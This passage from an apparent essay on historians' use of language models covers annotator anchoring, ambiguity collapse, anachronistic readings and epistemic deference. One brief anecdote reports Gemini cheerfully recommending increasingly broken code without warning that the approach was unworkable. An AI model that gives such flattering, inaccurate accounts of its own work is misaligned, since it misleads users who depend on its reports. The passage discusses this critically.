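Perhaps the annotators in New York changed their labels because GPT-4 was right. Someone choosing among 20 categories will overlook some, and a good suggestion can remind them. If GPT-4 was right, 0.79 is the fairer measure of its accuracy, and the labels people chose without its suggestions were less accurate.

*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for this reply. Three trained coders and five language models separately applied a 72-code codebook to messages that teachers had sent to an AI service. The coders agreed with each other far more than with the models, which researchers would normally take as a sign that the models had done badly. An education researcher then compared pairs of label sets for the same message without knowing who had produced them. When the researcher preferred one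 set in a pair from a coder and a model, it was the coder's 51.5% of the time, about what chance would produce. The researcher preferred Claude Opus 4.8's labels to the coders' in 59% of comparisons, and GPT-4o's in only 40%. For some codes, such as one for teaching language and literacy skills, the coders often agreed with each other, but the researcher still favoured the models' labels.

So unassisted human labels are not automatically correct. But one judge's opinion is weak evidence that models match trained coders, particularly because the best models applied slightly more codes per message than people did, and the judge may have preferred fuller answers. Nobody in this study reviewed suggestions, so it shows that models can make good suggestions, but not that people accept them because they are good.

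Researchers can distinguish persuasion from anchoring because the two lead to different predictions. People persuaded by good labels should reject bad ones, which researchers can test by planting errors, as Beck and colleagues did. People persuaded by the text should also reach much the same labels whichever model they started from, while anchored people should stay close to the suggestions they saw. If review has improved the labels, judges who don't know the source should prefer the reviewed ones.

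Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, used the last two of these tests long before ChatGPT. Their annotators were five students with months of training and practice in marking grammatical structure. For each of 360 sentences, one student marked the structure from scratch, a second reviewed those markings, and two others each reviewed the output of a different parser, a program that marks grammatical structure automatically. None of the reviewers knew where the markings had come from.

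The two parsers were equally accurate, at about 82%, when scored against markings that people had made from scratch. Each scored 88% or 89% against the reviewed version of its own output, and between 84% and 85% against the reviewed version of the other's. The students had therefore stayed close to whichever parser they started from. The fifth student, judging blind, preferred the markings made from scratch in roughly 60% of disagreements, and in between 74% and 85% of those where a reviewer had approved something that neither the other parser nor the human version supported. The reviewed markings were worse than those made from scratch, so the students can't have followed the parsers mainly because better labels persuaded them.

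The parsers were less accurate than the students. If a model were more accurate than its reviewers, anchoring would tend to improve the labels, and current models may already be that accurate for some of the codes in Liu and colleagues' study. But the reviewed labels would still be useless as a test of the model, because anchoring pulls them toward the model's own suggestions.

Schroeder and colleagues' results can't show which explanation holds for their annotators, but the data they released probably could. They score GPT-4 and Llama each against labels influenced by that model's own suggestions. If people accepted the suggestions because they were better labels, GPT-4 should score nearly as well against the labels of people who saw Llama's suggestions.

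### Warnings, rewards and second models

Telling people about anchoring seems to do little. In one condition, Akter and colleagues warned their analysts to be sceptical of the model's suggestions, and agreement with the model fell only from 73.4% to 71.4%. The analysts also worked faster after the warning, but they did this condition last, so the speed may have come from practice. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants, which had no consistent effect. People who were already sceptical of AI caught more of the planted errors, but they also changed more figures that were right.

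People can become less likely to reject a suggestion when rejecting it takes extra work. In half of the cases, Beck and colleagues required people who rejected a figure to type in the right one, and people in those cases rejected fewer figures, both correct and incorrect. Review forms should therefore make accepting a label take as much work as changing it. This won't be enough, since Berzak and colleagues made their students actively approve every word's markings and still found strong anchoring.

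Replacing the human reviewer with another model doesn't solve the problem either if that model can see the first one's answer. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) found that showing a model an earlier wrong label prevented 48% of the corrections it would otherwise have made and changed 10% of its correct judgements to the wrong label.

Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing annotators several alternatives, or the model's confidence, instead of a single set of labels. Apart from the small trial of arguments for and against an answer, there is little direct evidence that alternatives help, but there is some indirect evidence. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that several models labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts they labelled differently. Showing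 the historian that two models disagree about the young naturalist would at least mark the letter as a hard case, which a single confident label hides.

### Judging before seeing the suggestion

The most promising remedy is to make people record their own label before they see the model's. This is a kind of cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people stop and think before they accept a suggestion. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises evidence that these designs reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions, but that three of them failed in an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs helped least with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Those that work best also tend to annoy their users, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes, so a tired annotator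 with 5,000 letters left has a reason to enter an arbitrary label and move on.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, presumably because they had become attached to their first answers. Judging first therefore has mixed results as a way of getting the best final label. It works much better for testing the model, because the first label is independent of the model's even if the annotator later revises their answer.

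The benefit depends on what researchers do with the human and model labels. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset for inferring facts about speakers from what they say, annotators saw the model's labels only after making their first judgement. The model found some examples that people had missed, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish did not look vegetarian. An expert then reviewed a set of examples chosen mainly because people and the model disagreed, and the expert's decisions became the reference labels.

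Having an expert review only the letters on which the annotator and the model disagree is efficient, but it reintroduces some of the circularity. If the only labels are "doubt" and "no doubt", every human label the expert changes becomes the model's label, so the changes can only increase agreement with the model. The expert also never sees mistakes that the annotator and the model share. A historian using this procedure should calculate the model's accuracy from the original human labels, hide from the expert which label came from the model, and include in the review some randomly chosen letters on which the annotator and the model agreed.

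## What is lost when a model does the interpreting

A historian can estimate how often a model misreads letters by comparing its labels with a blind sample of expert labels, provided that each letter has a right label. Interpretive scholars have other losses to worry about. A model may choose one of two good readings without mentioning the other, replace an old meaning with a present-day one, or sort the material into the categories most common in its training data.

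### Ambiguity that nobody decided to settle

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model gives only one, bypassing the argument through which people would normally settle the meaning. The definition includes vagueness, where a word has one meaning with unclear limits. "Doubt" in the letters is both ambiguous and vague. It can mean uncertainty about a claim or hesitation in presenting it, and even after the historian has chosen the first meaning, nobody can say exactly how uncertain a writer must be to count as doubting. The definition excludes words whose context shows which sense is right, so reading "bank" as a financial institution in a letter about a river would be a mistake, not ambiguity collapse.

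Their taxonomy has nine risks at three levels: the process of interpreting, the output, and the wider "ecosystem" of shared language.

| Level | Risk | What may go wrong | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Deliberative closure | People stop comparing readings | A model labels interview transcripts that a research team would have argued over |
| Process | Pedagogical erosion | Learners don't develop the skill of interpreting | A Khan Academy chatbot gives the green light in *The Great Gatsby* a single meaning |
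| Process | Displacement of interpretive authority | Developers settle meanings that publicly accountable people used to settle | A judge asks ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" |
| Output | Epistemic narrowing | Other readings and borderline cases disappear from view | An Iowa school district uses ChatGPT to find library books that depict "sex acts" |
| Output | Normative smuggling | The model's values replace the user's and look neutral | A hiring tool decides who is "qualified" |
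| Ecosystem | Interpretive lock-in | One reading becomes the default through reuse | A model translates an ambiguous phrase one way, and later editions copy it |
| Ecosystem | Monoculture | Different models all settle on the same reading | Models name the same few "prominent figures" in many languages |
| Ecosystem | Breakdown of shared meaning | People use one word for different things, or lose a vague word that let them cooperate | Models answer the same political question differently for different groups |
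| Ecosystem | Diminished tolerance for ambiguity | People get worse at leaving a question open | Popular articles warn that AI assistants make their users less comfortable with uncertainty |

The "landscaping" example comes from an American insurance dispute over whether the word covered installing an in-ground trampoline. ChatGPT said it could, but gave the opposite answer to other prompts. Critics usually object that such answers are unreliable, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that even a perfectly reliable model would be the wrong tool, because the question has no single answer. A judge would normally compare several definitions and publicly defend a choice, which a later court could criticise.

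Their example from qualitative research is closer to the historian's problem. In thematic analysis, researchers label extracts from interviews and group the labels into themes. They argue over awkward extracts, sometimes leave them in a temporary "miscellaneous" theme, and revise the other themes when too much doesn't fit. If a model assigns every extract to a theme, the researchers never see the awkward ones together. The diffident young naturalist's letter belongs with the awkward cases because it might have made the historian ask whether "doubt" was a useful category.

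The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often any of this happens. Some of its examples are weak. The Khan Academy chatbot was apparently speaking as Gatsby when it said the light stood for a hope of reuniting with Daisy, and a character can reasonably have a single interpretation of it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues grant that people settle the meaning of ambiguous terms all the time, and that a model often has to choose a meaning to be useful. Their best reason for treating models differently is that when a court or committee chooses a meaning, others know who chose it and can challenge the reasons. A historian who doesn't notice that a model has chosen a meaning can't give reasons for that choice.

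One remedy they describe uses a model's inconsistency to find ambiguous cases. A system for moderating online content checks each case against several paraphrases of the same policy and sends the case to people if the verdicts differ. The historian could try several wordings of the prompt about doubt and read the letters whose labels differ. Some labels would differ only because of random variation in the model's output, and the method would miss any ambiguous letter that the model labelled the same way every time.

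### Old words with present-day meanings

The 1911 edition of Roget's *Thesaurus* marks already obsolete words with a dagger. When researchers asked a language model for entries from that edition, it replaced period terms with present-day synonyms and included no obsolete words, according to *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026). The likely reason is that recent text dominates the training data, although the study didn't test this. *HALTT* (2026), which traces hateful words through time, reports that models similarly tend to treat words that are offensive today as though they had always been insults. This is partly why its researchers decided not to let a model judge the words' histories by itself.

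Modernising is most dangerous when it varies with the date of the text. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) tested how well models could infer past temperatures from old documents. With a few relevant examples in the prompt, a general-purpose model's estimates correlated with the expert record at least as well as those of the best specialised historical model. Without examples, the errors of models from six separately developed families all shifted warmer as the texts became more recent. The paper attributes this to a conflict between what a model has learned in training and what the document says. Presumably the models have learned that the climate has warmed. They have also learned that science became a profession, and might find more confidence in later letters for that reason alone.

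Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, had GPT-5.5 label 200 paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books for irony and six emotions, and compared its labels with their own. The model's accuracy on the emotions averaged 0.94, but most paragraphs presumably lack most emotions, so a model can score well by answering "no". The F1 score, which a model can't raise this way, was 0.69 overall and 0.60 for irony.

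These figures measure disagreement, and the economists admit that their own labels might be wrong, so they examined two of the disputed paragraphs closely. The first is from a letter by Thomas Forde, a royalist, about the execution of Charles I. Forde writes that the king's enemies now have "cause enough to wish him alive again", and would gladly carve *Utinam viveres* ("If only you were living") on the statue of him that they had thrown down. The motto comes from the Roman historian Suetonius. In the last years of Julius Caesar's rule, Romans wrote it on the statue of Lucius Brutus, who had driven out the kings. Forde uses this slogan against monarchy to mourn a king, but GPT-5.5 labelled the paragraph angry and sad, not ironic.

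The comparison is a little unfair, because the model was given one paragraph and Johansen and colleagues used the whole book, Forde's biography and modern scholarship. But the paragraph contains the king's death, the motto and the name of Brutus, so a reader who knew Suetonius could have seen the reversal without the extra material. The task may also have been at fault, because assigning seven labels didn't particularly require the model to interpret a Latin motto. It might have explained the motto correctly if asked, but the researchers don't report trying this.

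Other recent models have done well with much older texts. *Inspicio* (Ciletti, 2026) tested them on 150 occurrences of Latin and Ancient Greek verbs of perception, such as *video*, which can mean "see" or "understand". A model translated each sentence twice, once literally and once naturally, then proposed definitions and English equivalents. Software used these to rank senses from a large English database. With the best pair of models, the right sense was among the top 50 in 96% of cases. The figure was 91% for verbs of motion in Italian from the late Middle Ages to the present, and about 82% for a larger set of Latin and Greek verbs of motion.

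Finding the right sense somewhere among 50 is easier than choosing it. Still, when Ciletti read the failures, few came from misreading the sentence. More often, the model's definition was reasonable but matched a neighbouring sense in a database that divides meanings very finely. The method was also tested only on questions that have an answer, since two linguists who labelled the verbs separately agreed closely. Ciletti chose verbs of perception partly because English has good equivalents for them. For a word like *consul*, the database has no fitting sense, and the method could return only the nearest modern one.

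Models are worse at writing as somebody from the past than at recognising what such a person wrote. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 866 questions from English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. In one, the model must say how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, answering as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have in 1922. Basu credited Indians themselves, while a British government report of 1882 credited Macaulay. None of the models was fully persuasive in such roles, though Underwood and colleagues see clear progress. Reasoning models could usually recognise their own weak answers as weak when shown them next to authentic ones. A historian is therefore probably safer asking a model to compare two readings than asking it what the Victorians thought.

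*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) found similarly uneven results on questions based on the Chinese imperial examinations. The best models were competitive with about 20 history professors and doctoral students on historical reasoning, but on interpreting historical terms they were far behind historians who could look things up.

### Drift towards familiar frameworks

A model can also supply a framework that the researcher never chose. In *AI Sprints*, Berry (2025) imagines a sociologist who asks a model to find themes in interviews about precarious work. The model returns "job insecurity", "financial stress", "wellbeing" and "work-life balance". Each theme fits the transcripts, so nothing looks wrong. But the list may draw more on management consultancy and self-help books than on critical sociology, and it replaces questions about power and capitalism with questions about how individuals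 cope.

The example is invented, and there is little direct evidence of this kind of drift in real research. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a study by Wright in which models described concepts such as "democracy" and "free speech" in only a few generic ways, and rarer but reasonable conceptions effectively disappeared. This makes drift likely when a researcher asks a model an open question, but it doesn't show that researchers accept the model's answer.

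Berry uses the term "cognitive delegation" for the mistake of handing interpretive judgement to a model and accepting its framing uncritically. The term is close to epistemic outsourcing but puts more emphasis on the assumptions that come with an answer. Berry made this mistake while building a piece of educational software with Google's Gemini. Because the model had managed simpler tasks, Berry assumed that it could parse complex, partly structured documents. The approach was unworkable, but Gemini's replies gave no warning of this. They offered increasingly complicated and broken code and recommended it in cheerful terms, which encouraged Berry to carry on. On the second attempt, Berry realised that the code for extracting text was at fault and directed the model to a better solution, which it implemented quickly.

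Comparing interpretation with software is useful because broken code eventually fails to run, while a poor set of themes produces no such failure. Berry uses "competence effect" for the way a model's confident, plausible output hides a lack of ability. However, one person's trouble with software is not evidence about interpretation, and newer models may be better at recognising a dead end.

Berry's answer is the "AI sprint", an intensive research session of roughly one to five days. It adapts the book sprint, in which a group writes a book together quickly, and the data sprint, in which programmers and subject experts explore a dataset. In an AI sprint, the researcher chooses the question and framework, and the model produces what Berry calls intermediate objects, such as tables of coded excerpts or maps of themes. The researcher examines these for patterns, oddities and absences, then revises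 the prompt and repeats, keeping a record of prompts, decisions and failures. Sessions are short partly because keeping track of a long conversation with a model can take more effort than the model saves, as Berry found with a program of about 1,000 lines.

Berry also recommends that researchers name their analytical framework before asking the model to process anything, request several alternative schemes, ask what criteria the model used, and treat all its output as provisional. Naming the framework is the most direct protection against drift. The alternative schemes will help less if they all come from the same literature, and the model's account of its criteria may be a plausible story written afterwards.

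Nobody has compared AI sprints with other ways of working, so the case for them rests on Berry's experience. Berry concedes that time pressure favours patterns a computer can extract easily, and that a researcher alone with a model misses the disagreements of a mixed team. Researchers who work quickly and alone are probably more tempted to delegate to the model, so Berry is right to suggest combining sprints with ordinary collaboration.

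### What reading contributes besides an answer

Cohen (2026), in *Perils of the New Armchair Scholarship*, compares academics who leave whole papers to AI with nineteenth-century scholars who wrote about the world from their own libraries. He tried using AI this way himself, choosing a subject his wife studies professionally. Claude collected 232 U.S. state laws and regulations on child care. Cohen asked for a table, and within minutes Claude had produced a full report, using categories it had chosen itself, such as the ratio of adults to children and staff qualifications. The emerging essay seemed decent to him.

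Cohen's wife found serious faults in Claude's report. The data were mostly correct and Claude had invented nothing, but the trends it drew from them were clumsy and too broad. She also knew how real child-care sites can differ from the written policies, which Claude could not have learned from the laws and regulations. An expert directing the model would no doubt have got a better report. But Cohen could not have discovered what was missing by checking the report against its sources, because it was missing from them too.

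Historians learn to look for such gaps by asking who made a source, for whom and when. Forde's letter dates from the late 1650s, when England had no king, but Forde revised the letters before publishing them in 1660, the year the monarchy returned. The remark about the king's enemies wishing him alive again may therefore reflect some hindsight, which a correct label for irony would not have revealed. A historian would hesitate to use the remark as evidence of opinion in the 1650s.

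The other paragraph Johansen and colleagues examined comes from a 1647 pamphlet in which the witch-finder Matthew Hopkins printed objections to his methods and answered them. The paragraph contains the end of one answer and the beginning of the next objection. GPT-5.5 labelled it sad, while the economists labelled it angry and fearful. Both readings combine Hopkins's feelings with those of his critics. Someone reading the pamphlet from the beginning would know that the speaker changes halfway through the paragraph.

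Researchers who read the sources themselves also find things they were not looking for. *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’* (Finn and Khosrowi) discusses assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation to answer questions about major archives. Such an assistant would be good at finding letters that express doubt, but a search for doubt would leave out the letters about postage and dead birds. A historian reading those letters might notice that writers keep promising to explain an objection in person, and so ask whether naturalists had begun to keep their doubts for conversation, a question the pipeline could not test.

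Cohen thinks many new ideas arise in this way, from one person's circumstances, odd interests and habits of reading, and doubts that a machine could draw all of them from the existing literature. This is a conjecture, and models may well come to suggest excellent questions. Somebody would still have to decide which questions deserve years of work, and a historian probably could not judge that well without knowing the letters.

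### The optimistic case

In *Using Generative AI in Historical Practice*, the historian Fox expects scholars to gain far more than they lose. Historians can now search an archive for an idea instead of a keyword, get a usable translation from a language they read badly, and work through collections that once required a team. Fox also argues that historians are unusually well prepared to use these tools because they are trained to recognise bias, subtext and narrative strategy. As models do more of the searching and summarising, Fox expects historians to contribute mainly "agency", choosing a question and setting out to answer it, and "taste", judging whether the results make a convincing argument.

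Fox's advice on translation shows how this expertise can prevent a loss. A model asked only to translate a sermon by Caesarius, a sixth-century bishop of Arles, will give the gist. Fox would also tell it to identify every biblical allusion, keep Latin puns and ambiguous terms in brackets, and explain why it rejected other translations. These instructions preserve the ambiguity for the historian to consider, but only someone who already knew that such sermons contain puns and allusions would think to give them.

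The argument from training is weaker for pipelines. A historian can read a chatbot's essay for its slant, but has to go back to the letters to notice bias in the labels behind a bar chart. Fox acknowledges that historians who leave archival work to opaque models give up control of many small decisions about what they see. Fox also warns that an idea from a model tends to stay in the user's mind even if the user rejects it.

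The argument from access is much stronger. Comparing a model's reading with a specialist's close reading makes sense for one letter by Forde, but without a model, probably nobody would read most of the 10,000 naturalists' letters for this purpose. The model may flatten some of them and still lead the historian to a hundred worth reading properly, including some by obscure writers the historian would otherwise have skipped for lack of time.

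### Which losses better models could cure

If a future model could read any passage as well as the best specialist, it would recognise Forde's motto, keep the obsolete words in Roget and avoid reading a word as an insult before it had become one. Current models' failures on such passages come from limited knowledge or missing context, and researchers are already reducing them. Ciletti's model at first defined the Latin for "repeat a marriage" as if the verb alone meant "remarry", and clearer instructions solved the problem. Zichert and Simons describe how researchers train BERT-type models further on historical texts before using them to trace changes in meaning. Giving a model the whole pamphlet instead of one paragraph might have been enough for it to distinguish Hopkins from his critics.

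Some gaps depend more on access than on ability. Johansen and colleagues point out that many historical sources have never been digitised and that some of the scholarship they needed was behind a paywall. Even a model that was better at reading could not interpret letters that nobody has scanned.

Better tools can only partly solve the problem of ambiguity. An ideal reader would report that the young naturalist's letter supports two interpretations, and a well-designed pipeline would allow it to record both. But the right sense of "doubt" for the article depends on what the historian wants to find out. Even if a model chose one sense and defended it well, the historian would need to know that there had been a choice. Otherwise, the historian would publish an answer to a question they had not knowingly asked.

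The remaining losses occur because the scholar doesn't do the reading. A historian who never opens the letters will not be surprised by them, learn what they leave out, or come to understand them, whatever that understanding is worth when the answers are already correct. The same would be true if human assistants did all the reading and handed over a table. A good assistant would at least mention the letters that didn't fit, and a model can do this too if asked, but the historian then has to read them.

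## Whether deference is a fault when the model is usually right

Historians already accept an archivist's dates, a dictionary's definitions and a laboratory's analysis of ink without checking them, and their work is better for it. If a model could read the naturalists' letters as well as the best specialist, historians could trust it in the same way, and one who insisted on relabelling every letter by hand might only add mistakes to a sound result. On this view, epistemic outsourcing is a problem only until models become reliable enough to justify the authority researchers already give them.

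Much of the case for deference is right. Nobody could do research without deferring to others, and models are already better than many people at some scholarly tasks. The remaining dispute is whether a model being usually right is enough to justify deferring to it.

### Why it can be rational not to think for oneself

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) makes the classic argument for deference. Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity is correct, but has the evidence for neither and might never manage the mathematics behind relativity. Such beliefs can still be rational, because a person can reasonably believe a claim without having the evidence for it if they have good reason to think someone else has that evidence. Those reasons are about the expert, such as their training and their standing among people who know the subject.

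Hardwig goes further and argues that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. A patient who reads up on a heart condition and then overrules the cardiologist replaces a better judgement with a worse one. The patient may raise an objection, but only somebody with the cardiologist's knowledge can tell whether it is a good one. People who never relied on experts would end up with crude and untested beliefs.

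Researchers depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and teams in five places searched millions of pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. No single person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not know how the team got a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the group.

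This does not justify deferring to anything that is usually right. Hardwig insists that a chain of people relying on each other must end with somebody who has the evidence. When a historian accepts an archivist's date, the chain ends with the archivist, who looked at the watermark. When a model labels 10,000 letters that nobody has read, the chain seems to end with a program. But a historian can rely on experts who labelled a blind sample and compared their labels with the model's, much as a chemist reading a thermometer relies on whoever tested it. These experts know how often the model is right about letters like these, which is good support for a claim about the whole collection but much weaker support for a claim about one unusual letter.

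Hardwig also assumes that the person deferring knows less than the expert. A historian of Victorian science who gives way to a model on whether the young naturalist was being polite is deferring within their own speciality. That could still be rational if the model were better at this, but the historian has far more expertise to set aside than a patient does. When experts disagree, Hardwig advises a layperson who can't tell which of them is best to suspend belief if possible. So when good historians disagree about a letter, the argument for deference supports leaving the question open.

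### Trusting a tool

Hardwig wrote about trust in people, and Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* extends trust to objects. Nguyen defines trusting a source on some subject as having a settled disposition not to question what it delivers. Someone crossing a field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests every step, whereas on a pavement they trust the ground and think about something else. Strong evidence can overturn this trust, but ordinary doubts don't.

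Nguyen argues that people need to trust without question because their attention is limited. They trust their own memory this way, and can trust a tool as if it were an extension of their memory. Nguyen and his spouse keep a shared shopping list on their phones, and whoever is in the shop buys what is on it without wondering who added each item. Accepting a model's labels without question is therefore not automatically a vice, since it may leave the historian more time for the letters that matter. But this trust saves effort by removing checks, so it also lets mistakes through. Nguyen describes today's gullible person as someone who lets new technology into their thinking too readily, including technology that can change without its users knowing.

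Nguyen's examples also help show when such trust is well grounded. Nervous climbers learn to trust a rope by jumping off the wall repeatedly until they are bored, and each fall tests whether the rope holds. A historian who accepts 5,000 labels in a row may become just as bored without learning whether any of them was right. To trust an old rope, climbers need to know what it has been through, and the manufacturer's good intentions aren't enough. Similarly, a model's high scores on other tasks are weak evidence that it labeled these letters correctly.

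Another of Nguyen's examples is a memory researcher who studies how unreliable memory is but never doubts her own recollection of breakfast. Similarly, a scholar may include a sincere paragraph on the limitations of language models in an article without having questioned any of the labels the model assigned.

### Reliable information and reflective knowledge

Hila accepts that people must take most things on trust, but argues that trust can give them reliable information and not reflective knowledge. Information is reliable if it comes from a source that is usually right, whether or not the recipient can say why. Reflective knowledge requires the person to understand the grounds for a belief and be able to assess them. For example, one person may accept that there are infinities of different sizes because mathematicians say the proof is sound, while another may work through the proof. Both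 are right, but only the second can see which axioms the proof depends on and consider rejecting one.

Hila doesn't expect everyone to understand everything. Commuters cross a bridge without checking the engineering, and the engineers use equations they have not proved. People should apply reflective standards in the work they are responsible for, and elsewhere keep checking that their sources deserve trust. This division is sensible and partly answers the objection. A historian may accept the analysis of the ink on trust, but not the meaning of "diffidence" if the article is about how naturalists expressed doubt.

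Hila's larger worry is that reliable answers will erode reflective knowledge. People have less reason to understand a subject when they can get correct answers without understanding it. If enough of them stop trying, fewer will be able to notice mistakes or improve the standards of their field, and future models will have fewer well-reasoned works to learn from. Hila acknowledges that a shortage of reliable knowledge might give people new reasons to think for themselves.

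Hila's argument is conceptual, and Hila does not measure any erosion. The premise that language models only pass on what people have already reasoned out is also out of date, because AI systems now prove theorems that nobody had proved before. The distinction still holds, because it concerns what the person who receives an answer understands, wherever the answer came from.

### Correct proofs that few people understand

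Mathematics is the clearest case, because mathematicians can remove nearly all doubt about whether an answer is correct. Proof checkers, which are programs such as Lean, verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Once they have, a proof that passes is correct no matter who or what wrote it, and deferring to it is about as safe as deference can be.

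In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

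Hardwig lets a layperson discount experts who have an interest in the outcome, as people famous for solving hard problems obviously do here, but their argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Somebody who only needs to know whether a theorem is true loses nothing by accepting a checked proof, but a mathematician who wants to know why it is true, or to use its ideas on another problem, still has most of the work to do. Mathematicians can do that work by studying the proof, so a correct proof delays understanding more than it destroys it. The lasting harm would come if they no longer had the time or incentive to study it.

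Interpretive scholars are more often in the position of the second mathematician. Few people have a practical need to know whether naturalists became less willing to express doubt. A historian asks because they want to understand how scientists came to write as they did, and a correct percentage is only a small part of that understanding. Interpretive scholars also have no program like Lean that can verify that a letter is polite rather than doubtful.

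### A humanities task that models do well

Models can be very good at answering questions about a passage when there is a right answer. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, tested them on 174 uses of "they" and its other forms in Reddit comments. The task was to decide whether each one referred to a group, to one specific person, or to nobody in particular, as in "a good teacher knows their pupils". This requires understanding the comment, because the word is the same in all three cases. More than 40 model set-ups labelled the comments, and 73 people labelled 48 each.

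The best model, Kimi K3 with web search, was right 94.5% of the time. A majority vote among 48 people with some claim to expertise in English or linguistics was right 86.2% of the time, and the 20 people whom Hartmann selected for attention and accuracy averaged 78.5%. One student scored 95.7%, higher than every model. On the comments this student labelled, the best model scored 89.9%.

The comparison slightly favours the models. Kimi K3 was the best of more than 40 set-ups, and most of the people were crowdworkers, whose self-declared expertise made no difference to their accuracy. But the local linguistics students averaged only 80.8%, so a researcher would probably have got worse labels by hiring one of them than by using a leading model. The claim that models match or beat trained people is largely correct for this task.

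However, Hartmann left out uses that were completely ambiguous, a rule that would have excluded the diffident young naturalist's letter. This was reasonable in a test of accuracy, but it means the study shows only how well models find an answer when there is one. Models also did less well when they looked beyond the comment itself, as interpreters usually must. GPT-5 was right 94% of the time when it answered without opening the surrounding discussion and 84% of the time when it opened it, although it may have done so for the harder comments.

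Hartmann's instructions classified "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many participants labelled them as referring to nobody in particular, apparently because the instructions also put statements about all members of a group in that category. These mistakes led Hartmann to decide that the scheme was inconsistent and revise it for future work. They explain little of the gap in accuracy between participants and models, since accepting the participants' answers on the three comments concerned would have raised the selected group's average by only about one percentage point. But the models tended to follow the instructions as written, so a researcher who had used only the best one would have seen excellent scores and had less reason to question the categories. Agreement with a scheme can't show whether the scheme is good, and improving the scheme is often the main achievement of interpretive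 work.

### Epistemia and its critics

Another reply to the objection is that inaccuracy is not the main problem. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi and colleagues use "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that people who have an answer feel as though they have judged the matter. They compare seven stages of human judgement with seven stages of text generation and find a gap at every stage. For example, a model has no experience of the world and no beliefs or values. Because they trace epistemia to how models work, they argue that it persists even when the answers are accurate.

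Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but think it rests on an unfair comparison between a human who has an education, colleagues, archives and institutions that correct mistakes, and a model largely by itself. Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat additions such as search tools and external memory as only partial remedies for what the model lacks. People also reason poorly on their own. They confuse correlation with cause and are overconfident, and science works partly because other people catch these mistakes. Telescopes and databases help produce knowledge even though they don't see or remember. Cabitza and Colombo would therefore judge the whole practice of using a model, asking which operation people have delegated and where somebody checks the result.

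They illustrate this with two clinicians who use the same model. One just asks it a question. The other uses a system that finds passages in an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary and shows where sources conflict. This clinician must verify and sign each statement before it goes into the patient's record. The model understands no more in the second case, but the clinician can trace a claim to its source and challenge it.

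Cabitza and Colombo make the stronger argument. If it were wrong to rely on a tool that lacks understanding, scientists would have to give up their instruments too. But their view doesn't mean that a good track record is enough. They point out that even a true statement can be faulty if it presents a disputed interpretation as settled or conceals what somebody did to the sources. For example, "The young naturalist expresses doubt" may be true under one definition of doubt but still mislead readers who don't know there was another.

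However, they are too optimistic about the signature in their clinical example. A clinician anchored by the model's summary may sign a wrong statement in good faith. The signature would then identify somebody to blame without making the record more accurate.

### Who answers for mistakes

A historian who publishes a false trend has to correct it and may lose readers' trust, whereas the model has no reputation to lose or duty to anyone. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* holds researchers fully responsible for work they hand to AI enhancements. It also opposes a view it attributes to Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, that concerns about authorship obscure the ethical and social issues raised by AI's outputs. The article is right not to set aside the question of authorship, because readers need to know whom to ask when a finding looks wrong. A company that sold a general-purpose model might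 share the blame, but it could hardly explain a particular claim about Victorian letters.

Researchers can defer to others and still take responsibility for their work. The 99 physicists put their names to numbers that many of them could not have explained, but that somebody in the collaboration could. According to a team member whom Hardwig consulted, the people who understood the data best drafted the paper, and the others then met to argue about the analysis. A critic who questioned a number could eventually have reached someone who could answer. A historian working alone with a model may have nobody to pass the question to except the model, which can produce arguments for wrong answers as well as right ones.

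Accepting the blame for a result is therefore different from being able to defend it. A historian can defend a percentage without explaining all 10,000 labels, by stating what counted as doubt, how experts checked a random sample and how large the remaining error could be. A chemist could defend an instrument's measurements in much the same way. But the historian needs to have read a letter to defend an interpretation of it.

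### When reliance becomes outsourcing

Whether a scholar is relying on a model or outsourcing judgement to it depends on the model's record on the task, the scholar's ability to detect its failures, the purpose of the inquiry, and whether somebody can take responsibility for the result.

The model's record has to be on the same task, with similar material and the same definitions. Hartmann's results, which are good evidence about "they" on Reddit, are poor evidence about "doubt" in 1831. A strong record also makes the remaining mistakes harder to find. If a model mislabels one letter in 200, a historian who checks 50 random letters has a 78% chance of finding no mistakes (0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78). Yet the mistakes might all be in the early letters, where they would do the most damage to a claim about change over time.

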